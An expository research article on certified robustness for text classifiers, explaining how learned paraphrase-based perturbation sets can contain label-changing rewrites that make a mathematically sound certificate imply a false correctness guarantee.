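# Meaning-changing rewrites in learned perturbation sets and the soundness of text robustness certificates

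## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier promises

A robustness certificate for a text classifier is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same label to every text in a specified set of rewrites of an input. Researchers began building these proofs because small changes in wording can flip a classifier's output and testing cannot cover every wording an attacker might try. A certificate's usefulness depends on the set of rewrites it covers. The first certificates used sets defined by rules, such as lists of interchangeable words. Some later work uses rewrites from a language model, which sometimes returns a sentence that has a different meaning and should get a different label.

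### Classifiers and attacks by rewording

A text classifier is a function f that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters, content moderation systems, and sentiment classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most turn the text into vectors of numbers, called embeddings, from which a neural network computes a score for each label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

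*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies a filter that checks a chatbot's incoming messages for questions about whether the chatbot is human. The chatbot can then disclose that it is a machine, as new and proposed laws require. The filter should label these questions "positive" and everything else "negative". For example, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" (errors in the original) should be labelled positive.

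People can word that question in many other ways, and a filter that recognises one wording may miss another. Rewording attacks exploit this weakness. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), a sentiment classifier correctly labelled a review negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but labelled it positive when "found" was changed to "discovered". *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same danger with a sentence that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful", which the attacker changes to "polite". "Polite" is fainter praise, so readers could disagree about whether the sentiment survives.

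The perturbation set S(x) is the set of altered versions of an input x that the defender wants protection against. The labelling oracle O is the function that gives the correct label of any text. Nobody can write O down as a formula, so in practice human judgement is used instead. An attack on an input x that the classifier f labels correctly succeeds when the attacker finds a member x' of S(x) that has the same correct label as x, O(x') = O(x), but that f labels differently, f(x') ≠ f(x).

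### The certificate and certified accuracy

A certificate for f at x proves that f(x') = f(x) for every x' in S(x), including members that nobody has ever written out. This is its advantage over testing, where a better attack may still succeed after others have failed. If the certificate holds, no attack that stays inside S(x) can change the label.

The oracle O does not appear in this statement, so a useless classifier that calls every text positive earns a certificate on every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the classifier has both the correct label and a certificate. On this measure, the useless classifier scores no more than the share of positive texts in the test data. Casadio and colleagues report a related figure, verifiability, which is the share of regions where a verification program can prove that the network gives every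 point the intended label.

### Two ways to prove it

The first certificates for text came from bounding the network's output over a whole region of inputs. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method of this kind, takes the vectors of all the words allowed at a given position and draws the smallest box around them, recording the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It then carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum reaches its maximum when every positive weight meets the upper end of its interval and every negative weight the lower end, so one calculation gives limits for every input in the region. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label still exceeds the highest possible score of every other label at the last layer, no input in the region can change the prediction. The box also contains points that correspond to no word, so the limits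 are wider than necessary. The method may therefore fail to certify a robust input, but it never certifies a fragile one. The limits get looser with depth, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too loose to use on BERT, a widely used deep language model. Slower methods give tighter limits. Casadio and colleagues use several, including Marabou, a solver that can determine exactly whether any input in the region changes the prediction, for networks with piecewise linear parts.

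Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote. The method makes many random alterations of x, for instance by swapping or masking words, runs the original classifier on each and outputs the most common label. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied the idea to synonyms. A word and its synonym have largely the same pool of random replacements, so exchanging one for the other can shift a label's share of the vote by at most a calculated amount q. If the winning label leads by more than 2q at x, it therefore wins everywhere in S(x), since it loses at most q and the runner-up gains at most q. For example, if "positive" takes 90 percent of the vote, "negative" takes 10 percent and q is 0.3, the lead of 0.8 exceeds 0.6 and the certificate holds. Because the method needs only the classifier's outputs, it works on networks that are too deep for interval bounds, and Ye and colleagues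 reached a certified accuracy of 87.35 percent with BERT on IMDB film reviews. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, and it holds only with a stated probability because the true vote shares are estimated from a finite sample of alterations. The altered texts used in the vote need not belong to S(x), the set of texts that an attacker may submit.

### Word substitution and its assumption

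Jia and colleagues certified robustness over a perturbation set in which an attacker may replace every word of the input at once, each with a word from a short list. Each list holds at most eight close neighbours of the original word in a vector space designed to push antonyms apart. At test time, the researchers also removed substitutes from the lists if they made the sentence much less probable under a language model. Even with such short lists, the median IMDB review has 10^31 rewrites.

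Their best network, which they trained to keep the interval limits tight, reached a certified accuracy of 74.2 percent on these reviews. A search for damaging rewrites lowered its accuracy to 75.0 percent. The share of reviews on which the network gives the intended label to every rewrite must lie between these two figures, so the network is robust but uncertified on at most 0.8 percent of reviews. Conventionally trained networks fell to 12 percent or less under the same search. On unaltered reviews, the robust network's accuracy was 81 percent, compared with 89 percent for its conventional counterpart. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

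None of these figures measures whether the rewrites keep the original's label. Jia and colleagues chose the lists so that a rewrite is "likely" to have the same label as the original, relying on an earlier study in which human judges had found this for similar substitutions. Their notation then assumes that the label never changes, because it defines the perturbation set as pairs of a rewrite and the original's label. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) presented certificates for character and synonym substitution at about the same time, and it also defines robustness over changes that are "semantically invariant". Ye and colleagues write that they expect all members of the perturbation set to mean the same to human readers.

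This assumption is reasonable for single substitutions from a careful list, but it can fail when substitutions are repeated or the task changes. Jia and colleagues did not let an attacker substitute the same word repeatedly, because its meaning would drift. When they followed every chain of substitutions to its end, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words fell into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Casadio and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence entails another, although the same change would leave a favourable film review favourable.

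### What certificates cover now

Certificates now also cover other kinds of edits and much larger models. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) added certificates for reordering, inserting and deleting words. They do not certify against paraphrases of whole sentences, and they remark that such attacks have difficulty preserving the original meaning. *CluCERT* provides certificates for classifiers built on large language models, and *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides them for models that use different subnetworks for different inputs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers simultaneous changes to a text and an image. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) provides certificates for random, non-adversarial changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning.

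*CluCERT* and *CertMoE* both define S(x) as all texts that differ from x in at most d words, with no condition on the new words, so the sets are not limited to synonym substitutions. With d = 1, the set around "the film was good" contains "the film was bad". *CluCERT* draws its random alterations from synonyms and discards those that change the meaning too much, but this affects the vote, not S(x).

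Casadio and colleagues moved furthest from word lists. They had Vicuna, an open chatbot, rephrase each input, and they added some simple character and word edits. They then drew a box, which they call a semantic subspace, around the embeddings of the results. Their verifier must prove that the filter gives every point in the box the same label.

### Sound proofs and sound guarantees

A proof is sound if its claim about f and S(x) is true, meaning that f gives all members the same label, or does so with the stated probability. A guarantee is sound if the certificate implies that f is correct on every member, so that f(x') = O(x') for every x' in S(x). Verification researchers normally use "sound" only for the proof. Getting from the proof to the guarantee also requires that f is right about x and that every member has the same correct label as x. Certified accuracy checks the first condition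 on test inputs, but the proof provides no evidence for the second.

Unsound proofs do occur. In the *CertMoE* experiments, Wang and colleagues used standard tools to attack certificates that two existing smoothing methods had issued on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences. Depending on the model and the method, the attacks broke between 33 and 39 percent of the certificates by finding a text inside the certified set that changed the vote. The researchers blame the changing selection of subnetworks. That may not be the whole explanation, since the smoothing argument of Ye and colleagues requires only that the classifier be a function from texts to labels, and a network that selects its own parts still is one. The tested methods also estimate one constant in their bound from samples, which could produce false certificates on any model. Anyone can detect this failure by running the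 classifier on x' and on x and comparing the outputs.

An unsound guarantee can't be detected from the classifier's outputs, because they agree just as the proof says they will. Somebody has to read the rewritten text x' and judge what it means. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) has the user declare which edits preserve meaning and which change it. The check that follows is "purely arithmetic", so the arithmetic is still correct if the user has put an edit on the wrong list. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines the equivalent assumption that small numerical changes to an input preserve its correct label. Where some of those changes alter the label, protecting against predictions that change when they should not conflicts with protecting against predictions that stay the same when they should change.

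A single rephrasing can change a sentence's correct label. In the data for a filter that detects questions about being human, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the other speaker is human, so the correct label changes from positive to negative. If a verifier proves that the filter answers "positive" throughout a region containing the embeddings of both sentences, the proof is sound, and it implies that the filter will mislabel the second sentence. Casadio and colleagues observe that a region can in this way be "formally verified and empirically shown to exhibit embedding errors", where embedding errors are sentences of the wrong class inside a verified region.

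The harm in this case is slight, because the chatbot says it is a machine to someone who asked about something else. Casadio and colleagues also consider the reverse, a filter with a verified region that is supposed to contain only safe sentences. If a dangerous sentence falls in that region, the filter will provably classify it as safe.

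## How a generator defines the set and how invalid members enter it

When a word list defines S(x), anyone can read the list to see what a certificate covers. A learned perturbation set is harder to inspect because its members are the outputs of a trained generator, such as a paraphrase model. Some of these outputs differ in meaning from x. Those whose correct label also differs from the label of x are invalid members, while the others do not weaken the guarantee.

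Casadio and colleagues report that Vicuna can rephrase "How long will I be contagious?" as "How many years will I be contagious?" The rewrite changes the meaning by assuming an illness that lasts for years. A filter that separates medical questions from all other messages should label both sentences as medical, so the rewrite is valid for that filter. It might not be valid for a filter that grades how serious a question is.

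### Learning a set from pairs of examples

The general method comes from work on images. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, wanted classifiers that withstand changes such as fog or different lighting. People recognise objects despite such changes, but nobody can write a formula that describes every image fog might produce. It is easier to collect pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. One of their datasets pairs small photographs with copies altered by one of 12 artificial corruptions, such as blur, fog or snow. Another contains about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

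From these pairs they train a generator g(z, x). It takes the original x and a list of numbers z, the latent vector, and returns an altered version of x. The choice of z determines the kind and strength of the alteration, so one z might give a slight blur and another heavy snow. The learned perturbation set is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The permitted latent vectors form a ball of radius ε, and S(x) contains every image that the generator makes from a vector in this ball.

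Standard robustness methods work on balls, so Wong and Kolter could apply them to z with little change. For randomized smoothing, they added noise to z to produce the random alterations. At a radius of 3.9, their best smoothed classifier for the corrupted photographs reached a certified accuracy of 39.4 percent.

### What the two quality criteria measure

Wong and Kolter propose two criteria for a learned set, both of which compare it with a recorded pair (x, x̃). A set has the necessary subset property, with error δ, if it contains some x' whose distance from x̃ is less than δ. A set without such a member would miss a real alteration, and a certificate over that set would not cover it. A set has the sufficient likelihood property if its generator, averaged over random choices of z from the ball, gives x̃ at least a chosen probability density. This second property matters to developers who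 use random draws as extra training data.

Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, has both properties if its training succeeds well enough. The model has three networks. The encoder takes both x and x̃ and outputs a normal distribution over latent vectors that could describe the change. The prior network outputs such a distribution from x alone, and its mean and spread set the centre and scale of the ball that defines S(x). The generator turns a latent vector and x into an image. Training pushes this image towards x̃ and the encoder's distribution towards the prior network's.

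The theorem on the necessary subset property uses two measures of how well training went. R is a lower limit on the average log-likelihood of x̃ over the encoder's latent vectors, and K_i limits the divergence between the two distributions in coordinate i. Let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. A set of radius ε then contains an image within squared distance δ of x̃, where

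ε = Br + √(ΣK_i) and δ = −(2R + m log 2π)/(1 − α).

Here m is the number of values in an image, and B is a constant that approaches 1 as the K_i approach 0. In the proof, −(2R + m log 2π) is an upper limit on the generator's average squared error over the encoder's latent vectors. If every vector in a ball containing 90 percent of the probability had an error above 1/0.9 times this limit, the average would exceed the limit. So at least one vector in the ball has an error of at most 1/0.9 times the limit, and the K_i restrict how far that vector can lie from the centre of the ball that defines S(x).

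The theorem on sufficient likelihood bounds the average squared error over random draws from S(x) by δ times a factor that depends exponentially on r and the K_i. A low average error implies a high likelihood for x̃.

Neither theorem places any condition on the labels of the other members. Adding members to a set cannot break the necessary subset property, and a set of all possible images would have it with zero error. Likewise, in text, if x is "the film was good" and x̃ is "the movie was good", a set that contains x̃ has the property whether or not it also contains "the film was bad".

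The sufficient likelihood property discourages extra members only slightly, by reducing the probability left for the others. Suppose a generator starts to return invalid members in 10 percent of draws and otherwise behaves as before. The likelihood of x̃ is still at least 90 percent of its old value, so its logarithm falls by at most about 0.1. That change would be too small to notice for Wong and Kolter's small photographs, which each consist of 3,072 numbers and have a highest possible log-likelihood of about −2,823.

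Wong and Kolter also report the overapproximation error, which is the largest distance between the recorded alteration x̃ and any member of the set. For the corrupted photographs, the nearest member had an error of about 0.006, the average member 0.029, and the farthest that a search could find 0.17. Training does not guarantee a limit on the overapproximation error, because a function can have a small average and still have a high, narrow peak. In their example, the peak has height a and the average is at most 1/a, so the average approaches zero as the peak grows.

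They do not think the maximum should always be small, with good reason. A set of rotated handwritten digits contains images that are far from any one recorded rotation but still show the same digit. A small distance can also mislead, since replacing "good" with "bad" changes only one word but reverses the meaning.

### Faulty pairs and large radii

Invalid members can enter through the training pairs. If x̃ has a different correct label from x, both criteria favour a set that includes x̃. The generator may then learn the mistake as a legitimate alteration and apply it to other inputs. With text, the pairs may not be paraphrases. In some experiments, Casadio and colleagues used Polyjuice, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on paired sentences to produce counterfactuals. These are controlled variations of a sentence that may deliberately change its meaning.

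The radius can admit invalid members even if every pair is sound. Wong and Kolter measure how far the encoder's mean lies from the centre of the ball for each pair in a validation set, and set the radius ε to the largest distance. One unusual pair can thus enlarge the set around every input. For the corrupted photographs this gave a radius of 28, although half of the recorded alterations lay within 3.9. A radius of 5 includes all the motion blur but leaves out fog, frost and snow.

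In the lighting experiments, half of the recorded alterations lay within a radius of 7.35. At the full radius of 17, a search for adversarial examples found images in which dark shadows began to obscure the objects. The classifier had to name the material at each point of the scene, which a person might be unable to do in deep shadow.

Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their choice of radius can bring in unwanted alterations. They argue that against attackers, a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small. This argument is reasonable for a stress test, where extra members make the test harder, but less convincing for a certificate, since the user will take the proven label to be correct for the extra members too.

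### From rewrites to a verified region

These experiments all use images, which are points in a continuous space, whereas there is no sentence halfway between two sentences. The theorems would still apply to sentence embeddings, but they would only bound distances between embeddings.

Casadio and colleagues use an existing language model, Vicuna, to rephrase sentences instead of training a generator of this kind. They give it the prompt "Rephrase this sentence 5 times", followed by the sentence. Their sets also include versions with typing errors, such as "Are you a robt?", and versions with repeated, missing or reordered words. This yields 16 altered versions of each sentence in their main experiments with Vicuna. An embedding model turns the original and its altered versions into 17 points, and the classifier is a small network that takes such points as input.

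They then rotate the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and enclose the 17 points in the smallest box, or hyper-rectangle, with sides parallel to the new axes. Without the rotation, the box would fit a long diagonal cloud of points badly. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points, would fit more closely, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The box is the sentence's semantic subspace, the region that goes to the verifier. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) credits Casadio and colleagues as the first to argue for using such boxes systematically in both verification and training.

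The box is drawn around rewrites because of the embedding gap. In the narrow sense, this means that every sentence has a point but most points have no sentence, so nobody can translate a region back into the texts it covers. A verified region may contain no sentence other than the original. Casadio and colleagues tested this with small cubes of equal size around questions about being human. A verifier proved 89 percent of the cubes, but together they contained only 2 percent of 144,500 altered versions of the questions. Boxes around word-level edits contained 48 percent, and cubes of similar volume contained 38 percent. These boxes were much harder to verify, and the exact solver Marabou verified only 12 percent of them when the network had no robustness training.

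Broadly defined, the embedding gap also includes cases where the embedding model places sentences with different meanings close together.

### The list, the generator's range and the region

In this pipeline, "the set" can mean the sampled list, everything the generator could output, or the region around the list, and a certificate guarantees something different in each case.

The sampled list is short enough for a person to read, and checking a classifier on it takes only 17 runs and no proof. An invalid member ends up on the list when the generator produces one by mistake and nobody removes it.

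The generator's range is far larger. A language model samples each word, or piece of a word, from a distribution that normally gives every entry in its vocabulary a nonzero probability. Unless the sampling settings rule out unlikely choices, the range for any x includes practically every text up to the length limit. The range must then include invalid members, and only a classifier that gives all texts the same label could be certified over it. A useful claim must either limit the range with a cutoff, like Wong and Kolter's ε, or be about how probable the outputs are.

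When Casadio and colleagues report a verified subspace, the proof is about the region, which contains infinitely many points. A text belongs to the region if its embedding falls inside, regardless of who or what wrote it. The region always includes the sampled texts, but it may not include other texts the generator could produce. In the test with word-level edits, more than half of the altered versions fell outside every box, so even a proof for every box would not have covered them. A box may also contain texts that Vicuna would almost never write in response to x.

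### Errors in the rewrites

Casadio and colleagues published examples of faulty rewrites by Vicuna-13b. Because this 2023 model is much weaker than current ones, the examples show kinds of error but not how often a current model would make them.

Vicuna sometimes added content. A user asked why they get a bad headache when they do not eat enough during the day. One rewrite begins "Headaches can be triggered by low blood sugar caused by skipping meals" and then asks why. The user had not mentioned blood sugar or offered any explanation.

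Other rewrites took an expression literally. "Where did my period go??" is a worried question about a missed period, but one rewrite reads "I seem to have misplaced my period", as if the user had lost an object. "Hair loss!" became "Baldness is upon thee!", which is on the same topic but no longer sounds like someone asking for help.

Most of these rewrites are probably still valid for a filter that only separates medical questions from others. The headache question is medical with or without the mention of blood sugar. Casadio and colleagues note that added content would be a bigger problem if the labels graded medical risk, as they do in the original version of the dataset. They also left negation out of their edits to the medical questions, because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" makes the correct label unclear. Human judges who checked samples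 of the remaining edits and of Vicuna's rewrites still found some that changed the label.

### Texts that nobody sampled

A region can contain invalid members even if every rewrite on the list is valid. Suppose embeddings had two coordinates, and a sentence and its two rewrites lay at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The box around them is 2 wide and 3 high, so its area is 6, while the triangle they form has an area of 2.5. A sentence of another class at (1.9, 2.8) would lie in the box but outside the triangle. The problem is worse in higher dimensions. The basic classifier in Casadio and colleagues' experiments takes 30 coordinates. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and very few of them can be near any of 17 texts.

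Faulty rewrites also make the region larger. If the generator added a faulty rewrite at (5, 1), the box in the example would grow to an area of 15 and include any sentence in the added space.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* describes a way to detect some of these cases using two lists of edits from the user, those that preserve the meaning of x and those that change it. The check compares the largest embedding distance from x to a meaning-preserving edit with the smallest distance from x to a meaning-changing one. If the second distance is not larger, the embedding model has failed around x, and any ball centred on x that contains all the meaning-preserving edits also contains a meaning-changing one. Even if x passes, the ball can still contain a meaning-changing text that is on neither list.

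Larger regions are more likely to include inputs of the other class. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a study of guardrail classifiers, which screen chatbot prompts for harmful content. They drew rotated boxes around the internal representations of 9,900 known harmful prompts. For a classifier based on GPT-2, a single box captured 83 percent of new harmful prompts, but at least 44 of 100 benign prompts also fell inside. Dividing it into several smaller boxes let in fewer benign prompts but captured only about 61 percent of the harmful ones. With a classifier based on BERT, the smaller boxes excluded nearly all benign prompts, so the risk also depends on how a model arranges its inputs. Casadio and colleagues instead drew each box around the rewrites of a single sentence, and sentences of the other class rarely fell inside the boxes that were verified.

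## Why one label-changing member makes the guarantee false

A certificate makes a claim about every member of S(x). One invalid member is therefore enough to make the guarantee false for that input, however rarely the generator produces one. The argument has four steps:

1. The certificate proves that f(x') = f(x) for every x' in S(x).
2. The classifier labels the original correctly, so f(x) = O(x).
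3. Some member x' of S(x) is invalid, so O(x') ≠ O(x).
4. Therefore f(x') = f(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x'), which means that f is wrong at x'.

In the chatbot example, x' is Vicuna's question about taking pleasure in conversation. A reader who judges that x' should be labeled negative has shown that the certified filter makes a mistake, without running the filter on x'.

Step 2 only determines where the error is, because if f mislabels x, then f is already wrong on the original text. If the certificate covers a region of embeddings, step 3 requires a real text whose embedding lies in that region, since a point that corresponds to no text has no correct label. A certificate from randomized smoothing holds with a stated probability, and so does the conclusion drawn from it.

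So even a perfect classifier cannot pass certification at such an input. If f = O, then f(x') = O(x') ≠ O(x) = f(x), so the prediction changes inside S(x). An exact verifier will report this change, and the input will count against the classifier even though it labels both texts correctly. A certificate can therefore fail because the classifier is fragile or because the set contains a text with a different correct label.

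### The effect on certified accuracy

Suppose a developer tests classifiers on 100 inputs, and the sets around 30 of them each contain an invalid member. A perfect classifier can be certified on at most the other 70. If another classifier has a certified accuracy of 80 percent, at least 10 of its 80 certified inputs must be among the 30, and it provably mislabels a member of each of those 10 sets. It therefore labels every member correctly for at most 90 inputs, while the perfect classifier does so for all 100. Ranking by certified accuracy still places the perfect classifier lower.

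In general, if c is the certified accuracy and p is the share of inputs whose sets contain an invalid member, then the share of all inputs with a false guarantee is at least c + p − 1. When this number is zero or negative, c and p alone don't show whether any guarantee is false. If the certified accuracy in the example were 60 percent, anywhere from 0 to 30 guarantees could be false, and finding the exact number would require checking which inputs were certified.

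A large set can make p high even if nearly all of its members are valid. The median film review in Jia and colleagues' work has 10^31 rewrites, and the review counts towards p if even one of them is invalid.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, apply similar reasoning to images. They call a classifier robust at x only if it gives all the neighbours of x the same label and that label is correct for each of them. No classifier can do both where some neighbours have a different or uncertain label, so the data alone set a ceiling on robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they put the ceiling at 67.49 percent, while the best training method had reached 62.84 percent by 2023. The ceiling figure is less secure than the reasoning behind it, because it depends on an estimate of how the images of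 each class are distributed, which is hard to make for photographs. Zhang and Sun point out that reported figures can exceed such a ceiling. Researchers often do not know the true label of a neighbour and use the label of x instead, so they check only that the predictions agree. The 80 percent in the example exceeds 70 percent for the same reason.

### Sensitivity and invariance

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier fail. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* defines two kinds, both starting from an input x that f labels correctly. A sensitivity adversarial example is an input x* within distance ε of x for which f(x*) ≠ f(x). An invariance adversarial example is an input x* within the same distance for which f(x*) = f(x), even though x* has a correct label that differs from O(x).

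The definition of sensitivity leaves out O, on the assumption that changes no larger than ε preserve the correct label. When that assumption fails, the classifier's prediction on a "sensitivity adversarial example" may be correct, so even a perfect classifier can fail a robustness test. A certified input has no sensitivity adversarial examples, but every invalid member of its perturbation set that has a label is an invariance adversarial example.

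*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced invariance adversarial examples without limiting their distance from the original input. The later definition adds a limit because an attack would otherwise be trivial. Without the limit, an attacker starting from an image of an 8 could present any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

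Jacobsen and colleagues observe that the same mistake can be of either kind, depending on where the attacker starts. Suppose the chatbot filter wrongly labels Vicuna's question about conversation "positive". If the attacker started from "are you one?", the filter kept its label even though the correct label changed. If the attacker started from "Do you enjoy talking to people?", which the filter correctly labels negative, the rewrite changed the filter's label but not the correct one.

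Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define both kinds for text as "fickle" and "obstinate" examples, and replace the distance with sets of allowed rewrites. Fickle examples come from a set of synonym substitutions and obstinate examples from a separate set of antonym substitutions. One antonym substitution changes a question about the "difference" between analog and digital systems into one about their "sameness". A learned perturbation set has no such separation, since the same generator produces both kinds of rewrite. Even synonym substitutions can change meaning. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but "the whole competition of human kind" does not mean the same as "the whole race of human kind".

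### Why a better distance is hard to build

A natural remedy is to use a distance that matches the labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* calls a distance aligned with O if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Any other distance is misaligned.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of difference in sentiment. Changing one word turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was bad", while "an enjoyable thriller", an example from *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021), is also positive but shares no words with either. Any limit on changed words that is loose enough to include the thriller phrase also includes the negative review. Distances between word embeddings have a similar problem, because many embeddings place words that occur in similar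 contexts close together. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that "good" and "bad" often end up as neighbours.

With a misaligned distance, no radius works at every input. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, and suppose that some input x₁ with the same label as x lies farther away. If the radius is smaller than ε*, the certificate does not cover x₁, and the classifier may mislabel it. If the radius is ε* or more, the set contains an input with a different label, and a certified classifier provably mislabels that input.

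A learned perturbation set can be seen as an attempt to learn a better distance. In Wong and Kolter's construction, the distance from x to x' is the length of the shortest latent vector that makes the generator turn x into x', and S(x) is a ball in that distance. Lemma 4 of the tradeoffs paper limits what this approach can achieve, because it shows that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

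The proof uses an aligned distance to build a perfect classifier. It takes one correctly labelled example from each class and gives each new input the label of the nearest example. Only one of these examples shares the input's true label, so alignment ensures that it is the nearest. For sentiment, one positive and one negative review would be enough to classify every review. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs that the classifier labels the same and 1 otherwise.

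The lemma applies only to alignment, which requires every text with the same label as x to be closer to x than any text with a different label. A sound guarantee requires only that S(x) has no invalid members. A set containing "Are you a robot?" and a few obvious misspellings can easily meet that requirement, though it covers very little.

The lemma rules out an easy way to build sets that reach every text with the right label and no text with a wrong one. It does not show that recognising paraphrases is as hard as classifying. If the correct label depends only on what a text means, a perfect paraphrase detector could build large sets without any invalid members, since two texts with the same meaning would have the same label. But it could not classify "an enjoyable thriller" by comparing it with "the movie was good", because neither is a paraphrase of the other. For sets limited to paraphrases,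 the practical difficulty is finding a generator that never makes a mistake.

### Constant and exact robustness

Learning theorists have two measures that correspond to the proof and the guarantee. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study inputs that are strings of bits, where S(x) contains every string that differs from x in at most ρ places. In the notation used here, the two measures are:

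- constant-in-the-ball risk: the probability, over a randomly drawn input x, that some x' in S(x) has f(x') ≠ O(x);
- exact-in-the-ball risk: the probability that some x' in S(x) has f(x') ≠ O(x').

The formulas differ only in whether they apply O to the original or to the altered version. Certified accuracy bounds the constant-in-the-ball risk, which uses the original. If 80 percent of inputs have predictions that are both correct and certified, this risk is at most 20 percent. A sound guarantee concerns the exact-in-the-ball risk, which uses the altered version.

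The two risks are equal if every member of every set has the same label as its original. Otherwise, either can be zero while the other is positive. A perfect classifier has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero, but its constant-in-the-ball risk can be as high as 1. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with parity, a rule that labels a string by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so at ρ = 1 the correct rule counts as non-robust on every input.

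The choice of measure also determines which classifier looks best. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains that when the perturbation region grows to the whole space, the classifier with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk gives every input the same label, while the true labelling still has the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use a constant classifier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* to illustrate the danger of ignoring changes that matter.

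The constant version is still more practical, because it requires only the correct label of x, which the dataset supplies, whereas the exact version requires the correct label of every altered input. Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage but prefer the exact version, because they want an attack to count only if the classifier mislabels the altered input. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) also uses the exact version for problems in which many inputs lie close to the boundary between labels.

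Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate three standards that f(x') might have to meet: equality with f(x), which a certificate proves; equality with O(x), which certified accuracy measures; and equality with O(x'), which a user normally wants. They recommend the last as the definition of robustness and accept that the others may serve as approximations when nobody knows O(x').

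The approximation can be poor. Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules that answer "yes" only if every feature on a list is present. Suppose a learned rule checks 100 features, while the correct rule checks only 10. On random inputs, an attacker needs 50 changes on average to alter the learned rule's answer, but their theorem implies that at most 11 on average are enough to make it wrong. The attacker can add whichever of the 10 features are missing, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no". The learned rule looks very robust by the first standard because it ignores changes that matter.

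Gourdeau and colleagues also point out that the constant-in-the-ball risk can be zero only if the sets around positive inputs never overlap with the sets around negative ones. If a generator produces the same rewrite for a positive and a negative review, the rewrite's label must differ from that of at least one review, and no classifier can classify both reviews correctly and hold certificates for both. A developer can find some invalid members by searching for such duplicates before anyone reads the rewrites.

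### A proof that is sound for its stated set

A certificate guarantees only that the prediction is constant on S(x). *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* accepts that the proof behind one certified image classifier is mathematically correct, even though human judges gave new labels to many altered images within the certified distance. Such a proof is enough for uses that require only consistency, such as checking that a filter does not change its answer when someone adds a comma. But certified accuracy is not the same as accuracy under attack, although a buyer of the filter would probably understand it that way.

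Another defence changes the standard of correctness. In what Diochnos and colleagues call the corrupted-instance view, x' is a damaged copy of x, and the classifier must recover the original's label. The correct label for x' is then O(x), so the argument fails at step 4, because f is no longer wrong just because O(x') differs from O(x).

This is reasonable for some typing errors. Someone who types "Are you a robt?" means "robot", and the filter should respond to that meaning. It works less well when the altered text is also a message that someone might send deliberately. A patient who means to write "I can now breathe" might type "I can not breathe", which another patient might write because it is true. A filter that looks for emergencies receives the same words from both patients, so it has to give them the same label. Paraphrases are usually of this kind, since they are included because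 real users might write them. The corrupted-instance view therefore justifies certificates against noise that produces no plausible new message, but it does little for sets of fluent rewrites.

### Changes of meaning that leave the label alone

The argument applies only when a rewrite changes the label, and many rewrites change the meaning without doing so. Chen and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports the conclusion "we should have some outdoor activities". Replacing "great" with "bad" reverses the description of the weather, but the conclusion still follows from the second half of the sentence. The same replacement would be invalid for a classifier of sentiment about the weather, because it would change the label.

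Jacobsen and colleagues call a change "semantic" if it changes the correct label and "nuisance" if it does not, so the same edit can be semantic for one task and nuisance for another.

Many certificates, including those of a filter that only has to recognise medical questions, remain valid because a rewrite can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. The share of rewrites that change the meaning is therefore not an estimate of the fraction of certificates that are invalid, and for a coarse task it may be far too high.

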